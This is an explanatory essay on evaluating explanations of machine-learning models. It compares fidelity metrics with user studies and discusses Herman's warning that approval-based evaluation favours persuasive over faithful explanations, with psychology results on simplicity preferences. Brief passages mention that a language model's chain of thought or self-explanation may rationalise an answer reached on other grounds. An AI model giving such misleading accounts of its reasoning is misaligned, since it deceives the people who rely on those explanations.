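# Should Explanations of AI Models Be Tested by Computation or on People?

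## What does it mean to explain a model, and how are explanations judged?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning concerned with showing people why a model produced a particular output. A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a refusal, a label or another sentence. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the function's internal numbers, called parameters, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The largest models have many billions of parameters. Researchers have written many programs that explain such models, but they have not agreed on how to tell whether an explanation is good. Some compute how closely it matches the model, while others give it to people and measure what those people do or think.

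### Why nobody can simply read the model

Anyone with a model's file can look at its parameters, but there may be too many to follow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets a strict test for calling a model transparent: a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A credit score with five weighted terms passes this test, but a large neural network, which sends its input through many layers of small calculations, does not. Lipton points out that supposedly simple models can also fail when they grow large. An unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

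The inputs may be unreadable too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that many text models use in place of words. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models behave as they do, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly.

Credit decisions show why explanations matter to people who never see a model's parameters. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer went to court for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), ruled that the company responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that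 lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement, because it is not concise or intelligible enough.

US lenders work under a related rule. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even when the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but this is closer to advice than a requirement. The European court, by contrast, required explanations to be intelligible as well as accurate.

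### What an explainer produces

An explainer is a method or program that produces explanations of a model's outputs. Most explainers are post hoc, meaning they are applied after training to a model that wasn't designed for people to understand. The alternative is to use a model small enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short decision tree. An explanation can cover the whole model or a single output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these global and local explanations, and give the reason for rejecting a particular loan application as an example of a local one.

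Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the refusal: existing debts +0.40, a short time at the current address +0.15, income −0.10. A minus sign means the feature counted in the applicant's favour. A rule list gives conditions, such as "if debts exceed half of income and the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse." Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe an explainer called Anchor that searches for such rules. When an Anchor rule applies to another input, the model will very probably give the same output. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. The European court suggested something similar when it said the company might tell the customer the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

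Heatmaps show feature attributions as colour. In a photograph they tint the pixels that contributed most to the label, and in a text they shade the words. A written reason is an ordinary sentence, such as "We refused the application because your debts are high for your income." When a language model writes such a reason for its own answer, the reason is called a self-explanation. A language model may also write step-by-step working before it answers, called a chain of thought, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) counts as a form of explanation. Free text is easier to follow than a row of numbers, but it can contain material that was not in the input. Sun warns that even a coherent chain of thought may rationalise an answer that the model reached on other grounds.

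### LIME and the price of simplicity

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a widely used explainer from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. It is based on the idea that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple close to one input, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. To explain why a model put a text in a certain class, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text, each with some words missing, and runs them through the model. It then looks for a short weighted sum of words that reproduces the model's outputs on those copies, giving the most importance to the copies nearest the original, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

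Ribeiro and colleagues give the search a single objective, which is to make this cost as small as possible:

$$\text{cost}(g) = \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model being explained and $x$ is the input. For a loan, $f(x)$ could be the probability of refusal. The candidate explanation $g$ comes from a family $G$ of simple models, such as all weighted sums of words. $\pi_x$ measures how close an altered copy of the input is to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the outputs of $g$ and $f$ differ more near $x$, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of $g$. LIME returns the candidate with the lowest sum of loss and penalty as the explanation of $f(x)$.

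For weighted sums the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the same copy as a string of ones and zeros, one for each word still present and zero for each missing word. If the model gives a copy 0.80 and the candidate explanation gives it 0.70, the squared gap is 0.01. A near copy with closeness 0.9 adds 0.009 to the loss, and a distant one with closeness 0.1 adds only 0.001. Closeness itself falls off exponentially with distance: $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, with $D$ a measure of distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood.

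For texts, the penalty $\Omega$ is zero if the explanation uses at most $K$ words and infinite otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to ten in some experiments and six in another. With a larger $K$, the search has more explanations to choose from, so the best achievable match with the model cannot get worse, but the explanation gets longer and eventually nobody can follow it.

A computer can evaluate the loss term completely by querying the model and comparing numbers. The penalty term is meant to help a reader, and a word count is a guess about how much that reader can handle. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands of its user, but note that the formulas in the literature measure various notions of size. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, and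 left the choice of values to future work.

A low penalty also does not guarantee that a good match exists. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, no weighted sum will approximate it well. The building blocks may also be unsuitable. For example, LIME explains images by switching patches on and off, which cannot account for a model that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro".

When LIME works, it can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. These words have nothing to do with atheism, and anyone considering using the classifier would want to know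 that it relied on them.

### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

That case involves distinct qualities that people easily confuse. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also calls it persuasiveness, and stresses that it does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. Sun distinguishes the same three qualities but calls usefulness "utility".

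Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many papers conflate fidelity with plausibility or never name the quality being tested. They took the distinction partly from Bernease Herman, who in 2017 separated descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the user. The terminology is still inconsistent; Subhash and colleagues found that the same property may be called robustness in one paper and stability, or even fidelity, in another.

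Each quality can occur without the other two:

- **Fidelity alone.** The bank prints out every parameter of its model and posts the pages to the applicant. Nothing in them is false. The applicant finds no recognisable reason there, and no hint of what to do next.
- **Plausibility alone.** The bank's letter blames high debts, because a text generator has learned from human examples that refusal letters usually do. In fact the model turned on the applicant's postcode. The applicant believes the letter, pays off the debts and gets a second refusal.
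- **Usefulness alone.** Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with it, since they trust the model more when the heatmap looks sensible, yet it reveals nothing of how the model decides. To remove the sensible look as well, let the heatmap mark the first word whenever the model is right and the last word whenever it is wrong. A user who spots the pattern knows when to overrule the model.

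Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the heatmap is contrived. But they argue that any correlation between how sensible explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, regardless of how accurately the explanations reflect the model's reasoning.

Claims that an explanation is useful also need to specify the task, because the same flaw can matter for one task and not another. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on the listed features, so listing one that doesn't affect the decision is a serious mistake. The scientist can weed out such errors and would worry more about the explanation omitting a real interaction.

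Explanations are often judged by simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen them can predict the model's outputs. Lipton uses the word more strictly, to mean working through the entire model. Researchers disagree about what simulatability measures. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats it as a measure of usefulness, in contrast to internal fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss it under fidelity: when an explanation is not a program that can make decisions itself, a person can read it and make the decisions, and a researcher can then compare them with the model's. Neither classification quite fits. A person who predicts well has learned something true about the model's outputs, but perhaps nothing about how the model arrives at them. Bad predictions may also come from misreading an accurate explanation.

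### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classified tests of explanations by how closely the tests resemble real use, and many later papers have kept their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on experts doing real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. The experts do either the exact task or a shorter or partial version, which is used because it makes willing experts easier to find. Researchers judge the explanations by whether they lead to better detection of errors, new facts or less discrimination. In another example from Doshi-Velez and Kim, a system gives students hints on homework and is judged by their scores on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these experiments to include a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task.

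Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people but simplifies the task, so that lay subjects can take part at lower cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three possible experiments. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the one they find better. In forward simulation, they get an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal later changed this last task by asking people to predict the output for an input that the experimenters had already edited, which is easier to run on a large scale. These experiments do not all measure the same thing. A forced choice measures plausibility, because it records which explanation people prefer, while the simulation tasks have right and wrong answers.

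Functionally-grounded evaluation, or computational evaluation, involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. It is cheap and needs no ethics approval, and Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Their examples are improving the predictive performance of a type of model that people can already interpret, and showing that a new method gives sparser results, meaning results that use fewer features, than competing methods. In both cases, they require that earlier experiments on people have shown that this type of model, or this kind of sparseness, helps people understand.

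In LIME's terms, both examples depend on the penalty $\Omega$, the part of the objective that represents a human reader, which can probably be checked only on people. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares an explanation with a model, so a researcher can compute it without any theory of the reader. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a good score of this kind also needs to be confirmed by experiments on people.

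The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, treats understandability and accuracy as separate requirements for explanations. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) ask that a system give evidence or reasons for its outputs (Explanation), that the intended recipients can understand the explanation (Meaningful), that the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached the output (Explanation Accuracy), and that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident (Knowledge Limits). A clear but false explanation would satisfy the first two principles but fail Explanation Accuracy.

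Phillips and colleagues accept that the requirements are in tension. A public alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" rightly omits why forecasters issued it, because people have to act quickly, but an engineer debugging a system may need a long account of its internal steps. In their survey of measurement methods, Phillips and colleagues cite mostly experiments on people for meaningfulness and mostly computations for accuracy. The experiments record people's predictions, speed, errors or ratings. The computations include deleting the pixels that an explanation marks as important and recording how far the model's score falls. The survey reports a "key disagreement between philosophies" over whether meaningfulness or accuracy should count for more, and says the balance depends on the application, the users and the task.

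## What is the argument against judging explanations by user studies?

Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that testing explanations on people can undermine transparency, one of the main reasons for explaining models. Herman presented this short position paper at a symposium on interpretable machine learning during NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The paper makes an argument and two proposals but includes no experiment.

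### How approval could reward persuasion

Herman distinguishes between descriptive and persuasive strategies for producing explanations. Suppose a bank explains each refusal by listing five features. With a descriptive strategy, it looks for the list that best reproduces the model's behaviour. With a persuasive strategy, it accepts a less faithful list that better suits the applicant's preferences, knowledge or expectations. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds of explanation by purpose. Descriptive explanations serve transparency, while persuasive ones are meant to build the user's trust and understanding. The paper adds that researchers often regard the free-text explanations of language models as persuasive.

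Persuasion in this sense need not be dishonest. A doctor who says a drug "thins the blood" gives up some accuracy (the drug slows clotting) so that the patient can follow. The doctor knows this and could give the longer account. Herman worries about explanations that lose accuracy without anyone noticing, because the loss happened while researchers were choosing between methods.

People's judgements of explanations reflect what Herman calls "implicit human cognitive bias", meaning tendencies of human thinking that influence a rating even though no formula or paper mentions them. An explainer that happens to suit these tendencies gets higher ratings, which could help its inventors publish. Other researchers could then copy the published method and test their own versions on people with the same tendencies. After several rounds, the popular methods would suit human taste fairly well, even if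 every researcher was trying to describe models accurately.

Raters usually can't tell how accurately an explanation reflects the model. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal lists twelve factors and reproduces 95% of the model's decisions on similar applicants, while another cites only high debts and reproduces 80%. Someone who knew these percentages might well choose the longer explanation. But people need explanations because they can't follow the model itself, so a typical rater sees a long explanation and a short one without knowing which is more accurate.

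Herman's warning also applies to some computational evaluation, which later accounts of the paper tend to leave out. In the abstract, Herman suggests that "functional interpretability may be correlated with cognitive function and user preferences", and warns about evaluating and optimising with "functional metrics". The wording seems to follow Doshi-Velez and Kim's functionally-grounded tests, whose formulas are supposed to be based on earlier experiments with people. If those experiments recorded what people like, then a formula that rewards short rule lists builds in that preference, even though the test itself involves no people. This objection applies to LIME's complexity penalty but not to its loss term, which only compares the explanation's numbers with the model's.

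### Two proposed remedies

Herman proposed two ways to separate users' preferences from the description of the model, so that researchers keep control of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

One option is to have a program produce the most faithful explanation it can, and then to simplify that explanation for the reader in a separate step. In Herman's example, CART (classification and regression trees), a standard method for growing decision trees, might grow a tree of depth 40, in which a case passes through up to 40 yes-or-no questions. The second step would cut the tree to depth 10. Both trees remain available, so anyone can compare them. If the deep tree agreed with the model on 96% of cases and the shallow one on 85%, simplification would have lowered agreement by 11 percentage points, and a reader who distrusted the short version could ask for the long one.

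This doesn't settle how far to cut the tree. A tree of depth 10 can still have 1,024 end points, though any one applicant follows a single path of at most ten questions, and only tests on people can show whether they can cope with that. The method also depends on its first step, because if no tree of a manageable size matches the model, the supposedly descriptive version already distorts it.

The other remedy is to write the user's traits into the objective that the explainer minimises. Herman's example is a term for the user's convictions:

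$$C_{\text{user}} \sum (y_{\text{user}} - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}})^2$$

Here $y_{\text{user}}$ is the output the user expects for a case, $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}$ is the output the explanation predicts, and the sum runs over the cases. $C_{\text{user}}$ sets the weight on the user's convictions. The term is zero when the explanation predicts what the user expected, and it grows with the square of the gap.

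A small calculation shows the effect. Take a single loan application to which the model gives a 0.5 probability of refusal, while the user expects 0.9. If the explainer minimises the squared gap to the model plus Herman's term, and is free to predict any value, its best prediction is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{expl}} = \frac{0.5 + 0.9\,C_{\text{user}}}{1 + C_{\text{user}}}$$

When the weight $C_{\text{user}}$ is 0, the explanation predicts 0.5, the same as the model. It predicts 0.7 when the weight is 1 and 0.8 when the weight is 3. A larger weight moves the explanation away from the model and towards the user's prior belief, but anyone can calculate the size of the shift from the formula, and a researcher can publish the weight or set it to zero.

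Using the term requires a separate study to find out what users expect. The term also covers only expected outputs. An explanation might predict exactly the refusals that a user expects and still cite reasons that played no part in the model's decision.

Herman wanted the user's preferences in the formula so that researchers could see and limit them, but a formula like this could also be used to satisfy those preferences. In the same year, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, advised researchers to learn from psychological work on which explanations people prefer, and to add criteria such as simplicity and agreement with prior knowledge to their models as objectives. They wrote that simpler explanations that people understand and accept may be more useful if the main goal is to establish trust. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) leaves open whether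 an explanation system should "exploit human limitations or seek to protect us from them".

### The argument as four premises

Herman's reasoning can take the following form, which makes it easier to test:

1. People favour explanations that are simple or that agree with what they already expect.
2. Such explanations can be less faithful to the model than the alternatives.
3. Researchers who select explainers by human approval will therefore tend to end up with persuasive ones.
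4. Observers will take the resulting explanations for transparency.

Preferring simple explanations does no harm when they are as faithful as complicated ones. The argument works only if the explanations people prefer are less faithful often enough to matter. Premise 2 is merely that this can happen, and how often it does will vary with the model and the explainer.

Premise 3 also assumes that user studies record approval, and many of them record something else. In forward simulation, someone who likes a misleading explanation will tend to predict the model's output wrongly, and the explainer will score badly however pleasant the explanation was to read. The argument is therefore much stronger against ratings and forced choices than against tasks with right answers. (It does not vanish there, since a person can predict outputs correctly for the wrong reasons.)

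Premise 4 concerns what people believe about the explanation. If every applicant knew the bank's letter was a rough summary, it would be no worse than the doctor's remark about thin blood. The harm comes when applicants or a regulator believe the letter shows how the model decides.

Researchers can't avoid the problem just by not trying to persuade anyone, because in Herman's loop, selecting explanations by their ratings favors persuasive ones even if nobody intends it. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a user study, cites Herman for the point that explanations can persuade as well as inform, but sets the persuasive use aside.

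### How the claim hardened

Herman wrote that interpretability "may be" correlated with user preferences and that, if so, optimising for it "could" perpetuate bias. A year later, *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field from MIT, reported Herman's warning more firmly. It said that researchers should be wary of relying only on human evaluations because these "imply a strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions".

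A reader of the survey alone could easily conclude that Herman had measured such a bias. Gilpin and colleagues also apply the charge directly to human evaluation, while Herman's conditional sentence concerns functional metrics. This isn't a misreading of Herman's paper as a whole, whose title mentions human evaluation, but it leaves out the suggestion that a computed score might have the same bias. They also omit the user's expectations and mention only simplicity.

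Herman withdrew the paper from the preprint server in October 2019. In the withdrawal notice, Herman cites dissatisfaction with "the writing and presentation of these ideas", retracts none of the ideas, and hopes to submit an updated and extended version in 2020. That version does not seem to have appeared. dblp's *Bernease Herman*, a publication list last updated in September 2025, has entries for every year from 2020 to 2025, but the paper is not among them. This is only moderate evidence, because the list also omits the 2017 original.

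So the argument never got the fuller statement its author planned, and it has no data of its own. The evidence for or against its premises has to come from experiments that other people ran, often for other reasons.

### When does simplifying become unethical?

Gilpin and colleagues credit Herman with asking when it is wrong to manipulate an explanation to make it more persuasive, and how to balance transparency against the wish for interpretability. They call it "fundamentally unethical" to win people's trust with a simplified account of a complicated system when those people cannot understand its limitations. They consider it worse if someone has optimised the explanation to hide undesirable features of the system.

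Gilpin and colleagues object to simplification only under those conditions. A bank would probably pass if it sent a one-line reason, said plainly that other factors counted, and offered the full list on request. It would not pass if it sent the same line to make a refusal feel fair, knowing that applicants would take it for the whole story. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* goes a little further and treats any pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, on the ground that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct.

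As a safeguard, Gilpin and colleagues propose a different way of comparing methods. They call an explanation more complete when it lets a person anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The most complete explanation is a record of every operation, which for ResNet, a well-known image classifier, means about ten billion calculations for a single picture. At the other extreme is a sentence that anyone can follow but that helps them predict very little. Gilpin and colleagues want systems to offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and want researchers to judge a method across the whole range between these extremes instead of at a single point.

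Suppose two explainers can produce lists of any length. With three features, explainer A reproduces 80% of the model's decisions and B reproduces 70%. With thirty, A reaches 85% and B reaches 97%. A study with hurried volunteers would compare them at about three features, where A looks better, but an auditor with a full day would want B. Herman's two-step remedy amounts to keeping a record of two points on the curve of agreement with the model against explanation size, the tree of depth 40 and the tree of depth 10.

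The curve still needs a scale for interpretability. Counting features or tree levels is easy, but these counts are the kind of formula Herman was suspicious of. Asking people brings back the original problem. Gilpin and colleagues never quite resolve this. Later in their survey, they list human evaluation among the accepted kinds of test, including tests of how well an explanation matches human expectations, a quality that persuasive explanations have. They also describe a system that answers questions about pictures and then writes a "because" sentence. Its explanations scored well on user trust and quality, although the system generates them after it has made the decision.

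### The case for simplified explanations

Several philosophers think that the critics ask too much of explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, compares machines with the officials they replace. When a town council bans tall buildings, people ask for the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, such as protecting a park, and can judge the decision on those. They do not need to know what happened in the councillors' brains. Similarly, Zerilli argues that a brief explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it predicts the system's behaviour well above chance, even if it does not match the system's internal calculations.

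Zerilli's paper gives the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies using snow in the background, which LIME exposed. LIME's explanation drastically simplified the neural network, yet it contained everything a person needed to reject the classifier's reasoning. Zerilli accepts that post hoc explanations can mislead, for instance by citing race as the reason for a high risk score when the model used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. But such an explanation misleads because it names the wrong factor, not because it is simplified.

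As Zerilli says, this defence covers only people who want to judge whether a decision was justified. Engineers who need to repair or improve a system need deeper explanations, and so does anyone faced with an explanation that doesn't predict reliably. Zerilli also assumes good faith, reasoning that the classifiers in question are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That assumption may not hold for language models that write their own explanations.

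Judging explanations by their brevity and predictive accuracy also tests their fidelity, at least to the model's outputs. A short letter that readers love would fail this test if it predicted nothing, so Zerilli's position does not support choosing explanations by reader approval.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explainers such as LIME by comparing them with scientific models. Fleisher accepts that an explainer computes a different function from the AI model and sometimes disagrees with it, but rejects the critics' conclusion that it therefore offers a rationalisation and little real understanding. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules do not interact, which is false of every gas, but it still helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours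 with a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. These false assumptions remove distractions and make the pattern of interest easier to see.

The comparison with science supports simplified explanations only if their readers know the limits of the simplification, as scientists do. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, accept that a simplified version of an AI model works much as Newtonian physics does. Engineers rely on Newtonian physics every day because they know it breaks down at very large and very small scales. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that to trust an approximation, people must know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Without that knowledge, it is "at best" incomprehensible and "at worst misleading". They doubted that local approximations were of much use to the people affected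 by decisions, and found that researchers generally avoided testing and documenting the limits of their approximations.

They give an everyday example of how such an approximation fails. A person takes a creature for a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told it has three wings, the person still thinks it is a bee, perhaps an injured one, but if told it has two, the person may decide it is a fly. Only eight legs and no wings together suggest a spider. No single weight for "wings" can describe this reasoning, because the effect of losing a wing depends on how many are left and on the number of legs. A feature attribution still gives "wings" a single weight, and readers can't tell from that number that it misdescribes the reasoning.

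More recent defences keep similar conditions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) holds that simplified explanations can give real insight, as long as users remain aware of where the explanations are inaccurate. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful description of a reliable model is enough for understanding in a weak sense, so fidelity is still required.

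Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks whether today's explainers are really comparable to the gas law. On the theory of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a model can be false in places as long as it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. At low pressure and high temperature, the forces between gas molecules hardly affect the relation between pressure and volume, so physicists can ignore them. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM simplified a model of nitrogen pollution by assuming that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. This simplification did affect the result, because it put too much of the blame on farms, and it was later removed.

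Sullivan turns this into tests for explainers. One test checks whether the explanation gives the same output as the model for every input. Another removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still makes the same decision. SHAP is an explainer that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features. On the evidence Sullivan reviews, neither SHAP nor LIME reliably passes these tests. In one comparison, even the best method fell just short of 85% agreement with the model, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers had built models for which LIME and SHAP gave explanations that hid the most important feature.

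These standards make the second of Herman's premises more precise. A bank's letter that omits a factor worth 0.01 of the refusal score is less faithful than the full list, but nobody is worse off, whereas a letter of the same length that omits the applicant's postcode is deceptive if the postcode decided the refusal. Readers who prefer short letters will like both equally.

An explainer can pass the mathematical tests and still fail with its audience. The gas law succeeds, Sullivan notes, mainly because its users know enough physics to recognise its idealisations, but many people who receive explanations of AI decisions know little about machine learning. Sullivan therefore keeps a place for user studies, and suggests asking people what they think an explanation is for and what its limits are. A bank could ask applicants who have read the letter what else might have counted against them.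 If most answer that nothing else did, the letter has misled them, even if they found it clear.

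## Do people prefer simple explanations?

The first premise of Herman's argument is that people favour explanations that are simple or that agree with what they already expect. Psychologists have studied the claim about simplicity for decades, usually with invented diseases instead of computer models. Some of their experiments support it, and others found the opposite.

### One disease or two

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) starts with an older experiment about a woman who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People thought pregnancy was a better explanation than a combination of mononucleosis, a virus and a lack of exercise. They may have preferred it because it was simpler, or only because one pregnancy is more likely than three separate problems at once.

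To separate the two motives, Lombrozo told students about Treda, an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. Asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the single disease. Many of them said that one disease was more likely than two, so in a second experiment Lombrozo told 144 students how common each disease was.

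Of the 750 aliens on the planet, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms. The other two diseases were more common, but their numbers differed between groups of students. In one group's version, they affected 197 and 190 aliens. If the two diseases occur independently, about 50 aliens have both (197 × 190 / 750), so the pair is as likely as the single disease. In the most extreme version, they affected 610 and 620 aliens, which made the pair ten times as likely as the single disease. Even then, 39% of the students preferred the single disease.

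Lombrozo found that the students as a group behaved as if they had begun by believing the single disease to be about four times likelier than the pair, and had then taken proper account of the numbers:

$$\frac{\text{share choosing one disease}}{\text{share choosing two}} \approx 4 \times \frac{P(\text{one disease})}{P(\text{two diseases})}$$

When the pair was twice as likely, the formula gives odds of 4 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favor of the single disease, so it predicts that two thirds of the students would choose it, and 67% did. When the pair was ten times as likely, the formula predicts 29%, but a noticeably larger share chose the single disease. The factor of four has a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. Poor arithmetic doesn't account for the preference, because most of the students could calculate the chance of having two diseases when asked to in a separate question, and those who could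 were hardly more likely to choose the pair.

The preference also affected what people remembered. In a third experiment, students watched slides of healthy and sick aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had still chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated the single disease's frequency at 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

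In the last experiment, Lombrozo added a paragraph to the questionnaire stating how many aliens had each pair of diseases. About 73 had the relevant pair, and 50 had the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of the students who had earlier seen the same numbers without that paragraph. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one made much less difference.

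People seem to use simplicity to judge how probable an explanation is when nobody has told them the probability. People who rate explanations of AI models usually lack such a figure too, and their preference for short explanations might largely disappear if researchers printed each explanation's fidelity beside it. But fidelity is a different quantity from the probability of a disease, so researchers would need to test this separately.

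### Which causes count

An explanation that mentions more causes can still be simpler in another sense, if it leaves fewer of them unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, compared these two measures of simplicity. They described an alien with symptoms that two diseases together produce, and a third illness, Hummel's disease, that can cause both. One explanation was that the alien had caught the two diseases independently, which mentions two causes and leaves both unexplained. The other was that Hummel's disease had led to both, which mentions three causes but leaves only one unexplained. Participants chose the second explanation 83% of the time.

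In another version, Hummel's disease led to only one further disease, which caused both symptoms by itself. Mentioning Hummel's disease made the explanation longer without reducing the number of unexplained causes. 44% of people chose the longer explanation, close to an even split. Only 36 people passed the comprehension checks in this experiment, but a larger experiment with 291 people, who also saw how often the diseases occurred together, produced the same pattern.

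Explainers usually limit the number of factors, which is the first kind of simplicity. LIME's penalty, for instance, counts words. A bank might tell an applicant either "you missed two payments and overdrew your account" or "you lost your job, so you missed two payments and overdrew your account." A formula that counts factors would rate the first sentence as simpler, but people would probably prefer the second because it ties the facts together. If the model never received any information about the job, though, the second sentence describes the model less accurately, even though it better explains what happened to the applicant.

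### When people want more causes

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, contrast Lombrozo's results with those of Zemla and colleagues (2017), who asked people to rate 24 explanations of ordinary matters from Reddit, covering history, health, law and social policy. People gave higher quality ratings to explanations that seemed more complex and to those that named more separate causes.

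Real explanations differ in many ways at once, so Zemla and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. One of its six questions was why China's population was not shrinking after 35 years of the one-child policy. Some people read that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Others read that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third group read both answers joined. On every question, the joined answer scored higher than the average of the separate answers, and 75 of the 90 participants rated joined answers higher overall.

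A joined answer can't be more likely to be true than either of its halves, because it is false if either half is false. The raters must have valued something other than probability. Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable. In Lombrozo's experiments, one disease was enough because it always produced its symptoms. An exemption for rural families makes population growth more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a second cause makes the growth seem closer to inevitable.

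This preference could lead people to favor false explanations. One of the answers about China relied on a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly. Zemla and colleagues think that people who aren't asked whether a cause is real may assume it is. An explainer could then earn better ratings by listing extra factors that the model never used.

Lim and Oppenheimer try to reconcile the two sets of results by proposing that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In one study, they described four events, such as a university having a great year, and gave either one or three supporting details for each. Averaged over the four events, people who read the longer descriptions expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex (5.59 on a nine-point scale, against 4.95 for the shorter ones). When other people wrote their own explanations, they used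 more words for the longer descriptions (about 31 on average, against 26) but named hardly any more causes.

Another group rated some of these written explanations. Satisfaction rose by 0.52 points with each extra point of complexity for complex events, and by 0.24 for simple events. If people wanted simple explanations of simple events, satisfaction should have fallen as explanations of those events became more complex. This study is better evidence that people like complex explanations in general, and like them more when the event is complex. The more complex explanations went into more depth without naming more causes, so some of them may also have been better written.

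(Lim and Oppenheimer also write that Lombrozo's participants changed their preference only when the complex explanation was at least ten times more probable. In Lombrozo's data the change was gradual, and the bias was worth a factor of about four.)

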